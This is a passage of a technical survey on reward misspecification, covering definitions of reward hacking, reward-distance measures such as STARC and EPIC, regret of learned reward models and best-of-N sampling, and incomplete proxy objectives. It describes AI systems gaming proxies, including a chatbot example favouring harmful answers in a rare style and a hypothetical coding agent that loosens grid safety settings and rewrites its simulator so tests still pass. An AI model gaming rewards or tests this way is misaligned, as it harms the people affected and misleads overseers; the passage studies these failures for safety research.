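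Some newer methods also work without inferring a distribution from the design environment. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of rewards defined by their correlation with the true reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens learning updates where the proxy is likely to be wrong. Its aim is a small average gap between the proxy and the true reward in the states a policy visits, which does not guarantee low regret. For example, a robot that never leaves its charger can have a gap of zero and still miss almost everything the designer wanted.

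A more basic failure occurs when the prior gives no probability to the true reward or anything close to it. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so more evidence only makes the robot more confident in some wrong reward. Suppose the robot represents terrain by brightness alone, with dirt at 1, lava at 2 and grass at 3, and considers only rewards that are linear in brightness. Lava's reward is then always halfway between those of dirt and grass. Once the robot learns that Alice prefers dirt to grass, it is certain that lava is better than grass. Cautious planning does not help, because no sampled reward makes lava worse than grass.

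Mindermann and colleagues observed this kind of false confidence. When the true reward was quadratic in the features but the method assumed it was linear, the posterior became narrow while regret in new environments stayed high. Maximum regret over such a posterior would look small, as it can in Regan and Boutilier's procedure when the set of plausible rewards leaves out the true one. Inference over quadratic rewards did much better, even though the designer still answered only questions about linear rewards.

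A broader prior makes it more likely that the plausible set contains the true reward, but it leaves more objectives for the evidence to rule out. Evidence from the design environment cannot distinguish between objectives that differ only over things absent from that environment. A robot that gives lava its own feature avoids false certainty about lava, but must then be cautious or ask Alice.

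## From errors in a reward function to regret

Caution and questions help when nobody has written down the true objective. A designer might also try to measure how far the written or learned reward is from the true one. The plausible set would then contain every reward within the measured error of the specification. Whether a small enough error guarantees low regret depends on how the designer measures it.

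### A proxy that never misleads

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a very strict standard. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its return can never lower the true return. A proxy r̂ and a true reward r are hackable if there are policies f and g with

$$\hat r \cdot g > \hat r \cdot f \quad \text{and} \quad r \cdot g < r \cdot f$$

and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy can never make a policy worse, whatever route training takes and wherever it stops.

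In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. Rounding the values can also be harmless. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy is hackable, because cleaning the other two rooms scores higher than cleaning the kitchen but is worth only 2.5.

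The proxies in this example that are unhackable are unhackable only because the robot cannot randomise. If it could, cleaning the attic half the time would have an expected return of 0.5 under both the true reward and the proxy that ignores the kitchen. Always cleaning the kitchen returns 1 under the true reward but 0 under that proxy. The proxy would then rank these two policies in the wrong order, so it would be hackable.

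Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can use any policy, including randomised ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because returns are linear in visitation frequencies, so if two rewards do not increase in exactly the same direction, some change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other, which makes the pair hackable. Any set of policies with some volume allows such a change. This includes the set of all policies within a positive tolerance of optimal, so ignoring policies that score badly on the proxy does not help. A finite set of policies has no volume, and if at least two of its policies have different visitation frequencies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward.

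The standard is demanding. For the robot near the vase, switching from staying still to the short route raises the averaged return from 0 to 2 but lowers the "care matters" return from 0 to −6. The averaged reward is therefore hackable, even though its optimal policy, the detour, has a max regret of only 2.

The standard is also too weak in one respect. A reward that is always zero is unhackable, because no change of policy raises its return. But every policy is optimal under it, so its worst-case regret is as high as possible.

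Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only policies it misranks are ones that training would never find. A dishwashing robot is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it matters little that its reward ignores climate change. They suggest counting a misranking only when the true returns differ by more than some amount. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the standard too restrictive and measures closeness by correlation instead. A designer needs a graded measure that allows small losses and limits large ones.

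### STARC distances

The ordinary distance between two rewards, treated as lists of numbers, doesn't reliably show how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by 100 can move it very far from the original without changing its ranking of policies. A reward with tiny values is close to its exact opposite, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove such differences before measuring anything. They let the reward depend on the next state s′ as well as on the state and action. Two rewards then rank all policies identically exactly when one can turn into the other through a combination of three changes:

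- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole run these terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can affect.
- Redistributing reward among the possible next states without changing its expected value for any state and action.

Computing a STARC (standardised reward comparison) distance between two rewards takes three steps. The first is to canonicalise each reward by replacing it with a single representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. The second is to normalise each result by dividing it by a measure of its size, so that scale no longer matters. The third is to measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

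There are several ways to do each step. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) choose the shortest representative of each reward function, divide it by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and take half the straight-line distance between the two results, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

For the vase robot's single choice among three options, canonicalising in this way means subtracting the average return from each option's return. The "speed only" returns of 10, 8 and 0 become 4, 2 and −6. Dividing these by their length as a vector, 7.48, gives 0.53, 0.27 and −0.80. The same steps turn the averaged reward's returns of 2, 3.5 and 0 into 0.07, 0.67 and −0.74. Half the straight-line distance between the two resulting lists is 0.31.

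The table gives this distance for several pairs. The largest loss is the biggest drop in true return that a change of policy can cause without lowering the return under the optimised reward. Both losses are shares of the range between the best and worst true returns, and the robot may randomise.

| Optimised reward | True reward | Distance | Largest loss | Regret of the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
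| Average | Speed only | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Average | Care matters | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Speed only | Care matters | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Care matters | Speed only | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the short route returns 2 under the averaged reward. Taking the detour four times in seven and otherwise staying still also returns 2, but its speed return is about 4.6, compared with 10 for the short route.

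### Sound and complete distances

Skalse and colleagues call a distance sound if it limits the largest loss from above. There must be a constant U such that, for all rewards r and r̂ and all policies f and g with r̂ · g ≥ r̂ · f,

$$r \cdot f - r \cdot g \;\le\; U \cdot \Big(\max_{h \in F} r \cdot h - \min_{h \in F} r \cdot h\Big) \cdot \mathrm{dist}(r, \hat r)$$

A distance between rewards is complete if it also sets a lower bound on the largest loss. For some positive constant L and any two rewards, there must be policies f and g with r̂ · g ≥ r̂ · f whose difference in true return is at least L times the same range times the distance. A further condition covers rewards that give every policy the same return. A sound distance is never small when the possible loss is large, and completeness adds that it is never large when the possible loss is small. "Complete" here describes the distance,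 not whether a specification leaves something out.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete. For soundness, they show that if two standardised rewards differ by at most x on every transition, then any policy's returns under the two differ by at most x/(1 − γ). A change of policy that does not lower the return under one reward can therefore lower the return under the other by at most 2x/(1 − γ). Undoing the standardisation turns this into a bound on the loss under the original reward. For completeness, they show that the largest loss grows with the angle between the two standardised rewards.

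They also prove that any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors, because the same largest loss limits each of them from above and below. A better distance could therefore improve the constants but not the general form of the guarantee.

Soundness can be used directly to check the adequacy criterion. Suppose the plausible set contains every reward within a distance ρ of the specification, and the normalising step divides by the range of returns. If the trained policy falls short of the optimum by at most a fraction e of the range, the worst-case regret is at most Uρ + e, as a fraction of each objective's own range. Imperfect training therefore adds only e to the bound. Measuring regret this way also puts the objectives in common units, although a designer may not think that every objective's full range matters equally.

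A small STARC distance is enough for a specification to be complete, but many specifications are complete without one. In the table, the averaged reward is 0.79 from "care matters", but its optimal policy loses only 17% of the range. The distance is large because a robot that switches from staying still to the short route improves its averaged return while losing everything under "care matters". That move does not affect the adequacy criterion if training continues to the detour. At zero tolerance, a reward of 1 for the detour and 0 for everything else has the lowest worst-case regret of any reward, but it is nearly 0.6 from each objective.

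Using the bound requires two numbers that a designer rarely has. One is U, which depends on the environment and can be large when γ is close to 1. The other is the distance to the true reward, which nobody has written down. A designer could try to limit this distance by reasoning about how the reward was learned, but such reasoning can be fragile. Skalse and Abate find that when a reward is inferred from someone's behaviour, very slight mistakes in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward, as measured by STARC.

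### Earlier distances and how well they predict regret

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the best-known earlier distance between reward functions. At the time, researchers usually judged a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaved. Gleave and colleagues point out that this can hide mistakes. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The system reaches A and looks fine, but if A becomes unavailable after deployment, it heads for C, the worst outcome for the user.

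EPIC removes potential shaping, then measures the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). If π_A and π_B are optimal for rewards R_A and R_B, the regret under R_A of using π_B is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

where K measures how well the chosen distribution covers the transitions that the two policies make. The bound can be very loose. With 10 states, 5 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 500. At γ = 0.9, the number multiplying the size of the reward and the distance is then 80,000.

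EPIC does not depend on the transition probabilities, so a designer can use it before knowing where the system will operate. For the same reason, it cannot give a lower bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues note that if the next state is random whatever the system does, every policy does equally well, and regret is zero however far apart the rewards are. STARC distances do give a lower bound, because they compare rewards in a particular environment.

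Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete by their definitions. The EPIC bound grows with the size of the reward, which can be huge even when all policies achieve nearly the same return. Suppose two rewards both give a robot an enormous bonus for walking through a wall, which is impossible, and disagree about everything the robot can do. If the distribution chosen to compute EPIC includes walking through walls, the shared bonus makes the correlation between the rewards almost perfect and the EPIC distance almost zero. Optimising one reward could still produce the worst policy under the other.

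Another earlier distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), does use the transition probabilities, but it has no known regret bound. Skalse and colleagues give an example of two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions. The two functions therefore rank all policies identically, yet the DARD distance between them is positive.

"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" tests 223 ways of measuring the distance between rewards, using randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards, it reports how closely each distance tracked the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same norm. Changing the norm raised the STARC figure to 0.873. With EPIC's way of removing shaping, one choice of norms lowered the correlation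 to 0.052.

The results were less reassuring in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, where Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances from samples. They estimated the distance between the true reward and four others on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimate was 0.90 for an equivalent reward, which should have scored 0. It was 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite of the true reward. The ranking is right, but sampling noise inflated the estimates too much to give a useful regret bound.

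### Why a low test error is not enough

Developers of learned reward models usually measure average error on test data, which is simpler to measure than regret. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 paper by Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, proves that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if the data cover every possible input. It also proves that, for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret.

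In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri defines a safe data distribution. Let D be a distribution over states and actions, r the true reward, ε an error limit and L a regret limit between 0 and 1. The distribution is safe if every policy that is optimal for any reward model r̂ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)|}{\max r - \min r}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

has a regret below L, as a share of the range of true returns. The adequacy criterion fixes the specification and considers every objective it might have been meant to convey. This definition fixes the objective and considers every reward model that could have passed the test.

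Suppose a chatbot can respond to a dangerous question by refusing, by giving a harmful answer in plain language, or by giving the same answer in a rare style, such as with an emoji in place of every space. Refusing is worth 1 and both harmful answers are worth 0. The test data are 60% refusals, 39.9% plain harmful answers and 0.1% harmful answers in the rare style. A reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the rare style 1.1. Its average error on the test data is only 0.0011, but the policy that maximizes its score always gives the harmful answer in the rare style, so that policy's regret is 1, the highest possible.

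In this example, a data distribution is safe exactly when each of the three answers makes up more than a share ε of the data. A reward model can make a harmful answer optimal only by overrating that answer, underrating refusals, or both, by a total of 1. This adds least to the average error on the data when all of the error is on whichever of the two is rarer. Fluri and colleagues prove that, without a penalty on the policy, safety is always equivalent to a set of linear conditions like these. In realistic cases nobody can compute these conditions, because they depend on the true reward and the environment.

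Their general results follow the same pattern. If D gives every state and action some probability, there is always an error limit small enough to make it safe. It is enough that

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2} \cdot \frac{\max_f r \cdot f - \min_f r \cdot f}{\max r - \min r} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L$$

and no general condition of this form can be looser by more than a factor of √2. The smallest probability in D makes the condition so demanding. Suppose the returns have the widest range that the rewards allow, the data cover 1,000 combinations of state and action evenly, and the regret limit is 10%. The average error must then be below about 0.007% of the range of rewards. If the rarest combination appears once in a million examples, the limit falls to 0.000007%.

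In the other direction, D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and D gives a total probability below ε to everything that policy does. A reward model can then give the highest true reward to everything that policy does and be right about everything else, which makes the policy optimal under the model. No error exceeds the full range of rewards, so the average error stays below ε. With many such policies, no distribution is safe. If 100 bad policies never do the same thing in the same state, at least one of them must receive 1% of the data or less, so an error limit of 1% cannot guarantee a regret below L, however carefully the developer collects the data. This applies to language models, which can phrase a harmful answer in far more than 100 ways.

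### Adding a penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers usually try to limit the effect of such errors by penalising the policy for moving away from a reference policy, such as the language model before this stage of training. A common penalty is a weight λ times the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In a one-step problem like the chatbot's, the policy that maximises expected r̂ minus this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r̂/λ).

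Suppose the chatbot's reference policy gives the three answers the same probabilities as the test data, and the reward model overrates only the rare style. The penalty makes a larger error necessary, but the error can still be small:

| Penalty weight λ | Average error that can cause a regret of 90% or more | Regret with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0010 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0019 | 0.00003 |
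| 1 | 0.0096 | 0.20 |

With λ = 1, the chatbot tolerates an error almost ten times as large as without a penalty. But even with a perfect reward model, the chatbot gives harmful answers 20% of the time, because the penalty keeps it close to a reference policy that gives them 40% of the time.

Fluri and colleagues prove general versions of both effects. The trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy if the data cover everything, the error is small enough, and the reference policy is not already the best penalised policy under the true reward. Like the guarantee for repaired rewards, this one is weak if the reference policy is poor. However, even with a penalty, a data distribution is unsafe if it gives too little probability to everything that some worst possible deterministic policy does. The stronger the penalty, the rarer that behaviour must be in the data for the distribution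 to be unsafe.

They also prove that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward model learns from comparisons between answers, high regret remains possible if, for every prompt, the reference policy has some low-reward answer that it gives rarely enough. Comparisons make rare mistakes even easier to miss. With two independently drawn answers per comparison, only about 0.2% of comparisons would include the chatbot's rare style, and the error in the predicted choice cannot exceed 1 however much the reward model overrates that style.

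The problem arises because the test and the trained policy weight errors differently. A test weights each error by how often the answer appears in the data. Optimisation moves probability towards answers with high scores, including those whose scores are too high by mistake. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) considers judging a reward model by the KL-penalised policy trained on it, and describes this as a prediction problem with exponential weights on the reference data. In the last row of the table, the trained chatbot uses the rare style about 88% of the time instead of 0.1%, so the error on that style counts about 875 times as much as it did in the test.

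### Choosing the best of N answers

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. A developer controls how hard this method optimises by changing N, which makes the effect of reward errors easy to follow.

With the reward model that gives the rare style a reward of 1.1, the chatbot's regret is 40% at N = 1, when it follows the reference policy. At N = 10, regret falls to about 1%, because at least one of the ten answers is almost certainly a refusal and the rare style seldom appears. Regret then rises to 10% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000.

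Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a regret bound with the same two effects. Let ε² now be the average squared error of the reward model on answers from the reference policy, and let C measure how well that policy covers good answers. If a good policy always gives the same answer, C is 1 divided by the reference probability of that answer. Ignoring constant factors, for N large enough relative to C, regret is at most

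$$R_{\max} \cdot \frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

where R_max is the highest possible reward. The first term shrinks because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely as under the reference policy, so it can multiply the average squared error by up to N. Huang and colleagues show that regret really can grow like the second term, apart from logarithmic factors. In their tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose and then fell as N increased.

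Even with the ideal N, regret can be proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, while the best possible method makes it proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001 before constants. Huang and colleagues give a method that achieves the better rate. It draws each answer with probability proportional to its reference probability times the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold, so an answer whose score is slightly too high gains only a little probability. With the method's caution parameter at a moderate 0.1, the chatbot would use the rare style in about 0.3% of its answers, however many samples it drew. The ideal setting depends on ε and C, which developers may not know.

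Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a bound that uses the largest error of the reward model instead of the average. Writing x for this largest error, regret is at most

$$x\left(\sqrt{C_{\hat r}} + \sqrt{C_{r}}\right) + 2R_{\max}\sqrt{\tfrac12 \log\left(1 + \frac{C_{\hat r} - 1}{N}\right)}$$

Here C_r̂ is 1 divided by the reference probability of the answers that the reward model scores highest, and C_r is the same quantity for the truly best answers. As N increases, the first term does not grow and the second shrinks to zero, so a reward model with no errors gives no regret in the limit.

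The largest error is a much safer basis for a guarantee than the average, but it is much harder to measure, because finding it means checking every possible answer. The bound is also loose. For the chatbot, x is 1.1 and the first term alone is about 36, although regret cannot exceed 1. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound when N is very large. If no score is wrong by more than x, the answer with the highest score is at most 2x worse than the best answer. The first term in the original bound is never below 2x, because C_r̂ and C_r are both at least 1.

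Aminian and colleagues also study a softer version of best-of-N, which picks among the N answers at random but favours those with higher scores. In an experiment with a small language model, they used another language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and the softer version reduced the decline.

### How typical the worst case is

A worst-case proof shows that a bad reward model could pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory suggests, and they leave open how many of the failures seen in practice come from the mismatch they describe. Huang and colleagues likewise say their bounds may be conservative, because average squared error may not be the most informative measure of a reward model.

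The experimental record is mixed. In their paper on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues cite work in which Pan and colleagues wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found that optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. But the experimenters chose those proxies to study the problem, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary rewards fail. Skalse and colleagues also noted in 2022 that developers who learned rewards from people had usually avoided reward hacking by taking some care.

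The chance that a reward model rates at least one rare harmful answer above a refusal depends on how many such answers there are and whether its mistakes about them are related. Suppose a question has 1,000 harmful answer styles, each with a reference probability of one in a million, and the reward model has a 1% chance of rating any given style above a refusal. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99.99%, so the worst case is close to what typically happens. If the model is always right or wrong about all the styles together, the chance is only 1%. Real reward models probably fall somewhere in between, since they give similar answers similar scores.

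The optimiser also has to find the error. If the reward model overrates ten of the 1,000 styles, these add only about 0.00001 to its average error. Best-of-100 sampling would draw one of them on about one prompt in 1,000, but best-of-a-million sampling would draw one on almost every prompt.

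## Objectives that leave out something that matters

A reward model can be almost right on its test data and still lead to high regret. Many written rewards are wrong in a simpler way, because they omit some of what the designer cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes how much harm this can do when everything people value draws on the same limited resources.

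### A feature the proxy ignores

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each feature that people value. True utility U rises with every feature, and so does a cost C. The robot can reach a state s only if C(s) ≤ 0 and no feature is below its floor, the lowest value it can take. The proxy depends on fewer than L of the features and rises with each of those. The robot keeps changing the world to push the proxy towards its maximum.

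If this process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy, and score higher on the proxy.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, and the robot can afford any state with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. If the proxy measures only happiness, the result depends on how low beauty can go:

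| Floor for beauty | Happiness | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 2.4 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.7 | 12.3 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.7 | 102.3 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −100 adds only 0.07 to happiness, but the robot gives up as much beauty as it can for that gain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem says when this happens in general. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set

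$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either unaffordable or worse than u. This tends to hold when each feature has diminishing returns or rising costs. Now take any incomplete proxy, any feature it omits and any utility level, however low. If that feature's floor is low enough, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to that level or below. The condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete proxies are harmless. For example, if the limit is x + y ≤ 5 and true utility is x + 2y, a proxy that measures only y leads to the best state.

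If a designer can only write rewards that omit something, every reward they can write fails the adequacy criterion, even if U is the only member of the plausible set. Better optimisation does not help, because the theorem covers every route the robot could take to the proxy's optimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no feature can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. A system that started with 3 of each proxy feature and 6 of each omitted feature would have begun with a total of 18. In their simulations, true utility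 rose at first and then fell below its starting level, whichever two features the proxy included.

### When the floor is not so low

One of Neth's two objections to the theorem is that the floor may not be low enough for it to apply. With a floor of 0, optimising happiness alone raises utility from 4 to 4.25 if the world starts with x = y = 2, but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts with x = y = 3.

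The other objection is that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can fail badly even when losses are limited. For example, if true utility is a function of x + y that always lies between 0 and 1, optimizing the proxy still leads to the same corner. This objection matters for the adequacy criterion because returns in a finite Markov decision process are bounded. Optimizing an incomplete reward can lower the intended return by up to the full difference between the best and worst returns.

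Neth proposes two conditions that avoid these problems. Under Minimal Balance, every state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Optimising the proxy then always has positive regret. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its floor today, and any state where it is at its floor is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Both conditions seem reasonable for things that people value, but neither determines how large the loss is, so a specification that fails with a regret of 0.01 may still be good enough.

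### Protecting what the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm disappears if the robot leaves every omitted feature unchanged. The designer sets the proxy equal to true utility with those features fixed at their current values, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the happiness example, a robot that starts at x = y = 2 and cannot change beauty raises happiness to 4, which reduces its regret from 2.64 to 0.64. The hard part is protecting features that nobody has listed. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's robot changes only what the user permits, but it has a list of features to ask about.

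The other remedy is to let a person change the proxy or switch off the robot at regular intervals. On its own, this guarantees a result no better than switching the robot off immediately, because the robot could destroy a lot of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness before anyone reacts. The guarantee improves if the robot never wastes resources, and so lowers an omitted feature only as far as it needs to. The person then rewards the features that currently add the most utility per unit of resources used.

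Suppose the world starts with happiness at 1 and beauty at 4, for a utility of 5. Happiness is easy to increase at that level, so the person rewards it. Utility rises until both features reach 3.32. After that, optimizing the same proxy lowers utility, so the robot must move slowly enough for the person to step in.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the person rewards only the features that add the most and the least utility per unit of cost, while the robot keeps all other features unchanged. If the utility function U is concave and the cost function C is convex, the world converges to the best state.

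Neth points out that this requires the person to measure every feature and how much it matters, even though the proxy was used because they are hard to measure. Neth instead suggests stopping optimisation when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy, which only requires knowing whether true utility is going up or down. This doesn't guarantee any improvement, and it assumes the system lets people switch it off.

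### A complete list can still fail

A proxy that includes every feature people value can still fail if it weighs them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers proxies that rise with every valued feature but may trade them off at the wrong rates. For each state in which nobody can increase one feature without decreasing another, some such proxy drives the world towards that state. This includes whichever of these states people like least.

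The regret depends on the size of the mistake. In the happiness example with a floor of 0, giving happiness twice the weight of beauty leads to a regret of only 0.17. Beauty falls to its floor when happiness has at least 19 times as much weight. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that disastrous proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

Rewarding a step towards a goal can also go wrong. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent leaves a waiting state, passes through an intermediate state and reaches a goal, which returns it to the waiting state. Suppose waiting takes 100 steps on average, the intermediate state gives a reward of −1 and the goal gives 200. Repeating this loop gives an average reward of about 2 per step. If the designer instead assigns the intermediate state a reward of 10 because it leads to the goal, the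 agent maximises this proxy reward by staying there forever. It receives 10 per step under the proxy but −1 under the true reward, the lowest average possible.

Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a real case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers trained an agent on a reward learned from people's comparisons of short clips. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent got stuck at the top of the ladder.

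### How much a safe reward has to convey

Patching a reward can fix any one of these failures, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that there are too many possible failures to patch in advance. They calculate how much information about the designer's wishes a reward must carry to be safe. In their model, the designer sets a reward over outcomes, and a very capable agent that knows its environment then maximises it. The true reward of an outcome lies between −1 and 1.

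The definition of safety uses two baselines. An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The best expected true reward of any uninformed policy is V₀. An uninformed reward also contains no information about the environment or the true reward, but the agent optimises it with full knowledge of the environment. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition. The best expected true reward from optimising an uninformed reward is V̄, and its standard deviation is σ̄.

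Marklund and colleagues call an expected value catastrophic if it is below the safety threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and passed simulation tests. An agent that does nothing leaves the grid unchanged, but a very capable one could loosen the safety settings that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrite the simulator so that the tests still pass, risking a huge blackout.

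The last ingredient is attainability. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. Let p be the largest attainability of any outcome. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across outcomes, and the true reward is independent of what the environment makes attainable, then a reward that reaches the threshold must satisfy

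$$I(r;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^{\dagger}\,\big\|\,\bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big), \qquad D(a\,\|\,b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward r and the written or learned reward r̂, in bits. If the designer conveys what they want in a message of fixed length, the message must be at least this many bits long.

### A plan for every environment

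A toy case in the paper shows where the two factors come from. One outcome in 100 is safe, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Each outcome also has a random label from 1 to a million. The environment picks one label, and the agent can bring about only outcomes with that label, so attainability is one in a million.

The designer has to write the reward before knowing which label will come up. For each label, the agent will choose the outcome with the highest written reward, so the reward determines a million choices, one per label. Outcomes with different labels have independent rewards, so getting one choice right doesn't help with the others, and the total information the designer must supply is the sum of what each label requires.

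The other factor is the cost of each entry. Identifying an outcome that is certain to be safe takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the threshold is 0.5, the entries need to be right only half the time on average, which takes less:

$$D(0.5\,\|\,0.01) = 0.5\log_2 50 + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33$$

In the toy case, rewards are never negative, so the baseline is V̄, or 0.01. With a million entries, the total is about 2.3 million bits. Letting the message length depend on the true reward lowers this bound by only about 23 bits.

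That is under 300 kilobytes, less than many photographs, so these values do not make a safe reward impractical. The bound grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the baseline, but in direct proportion to 1 divided by the attainability:

| Baseline | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 0.29 megabytes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 in a million | 21 megabytes |
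| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 0.29 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 291 terabytes |
| 2 to the power of −16 trillion | 1 in a million | 1 million terabytes |

The last row roughly matches Marklund and colleagues' estimate for the coding agent. They suppose that specifying one outcome, a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the plan needs millions or billions of outcomes. But identifying a safe outcome can take far fewer bits than describing one in full. If one record in 100 is safe, 6.6 bits are enough on average to point to a safe one, however long the records are. An entry needs a terabyte only if safe outcomes are as rare as the last row requires. They could be that rare, because almost every possible terabyte of data is noise, but Marklund and colleagues don't estimate how rare they are.

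### What this implies for regret

The theorem concerns expected value, averaged over the objectives the designer might have and the environments the agent might face. It doesn't directly address the largest regret over a plausible set, but a limit on the largest regret also limits average regret. In the toy case, some safe outcome is always attainable, so the best achievable value is 1. If regret were never above 0.5, expected value would be at least 0.5, and the reward would need at least 2.3 million bits. A reward with less information must therefore have regret above 0.5 under some objective in some environment.

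The designer's message narrows the set of plausible objectives. The theorem gives a minimum amount of narrowing needed for low worst-case regret, but not an amount that guarantees it. A reward can reach the threshold on average and still have a regret of 1 under some objective that the message does not rule out.

### If similar outcomes have similar rewards

Independence across outcomes is a very strong assumption, because it means that an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about an almost identical blackout a minute later. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Every outcome in a group has the same reward, and different groups have independent rewards. The bound is the same, except that p is now the largest attainability of any group.

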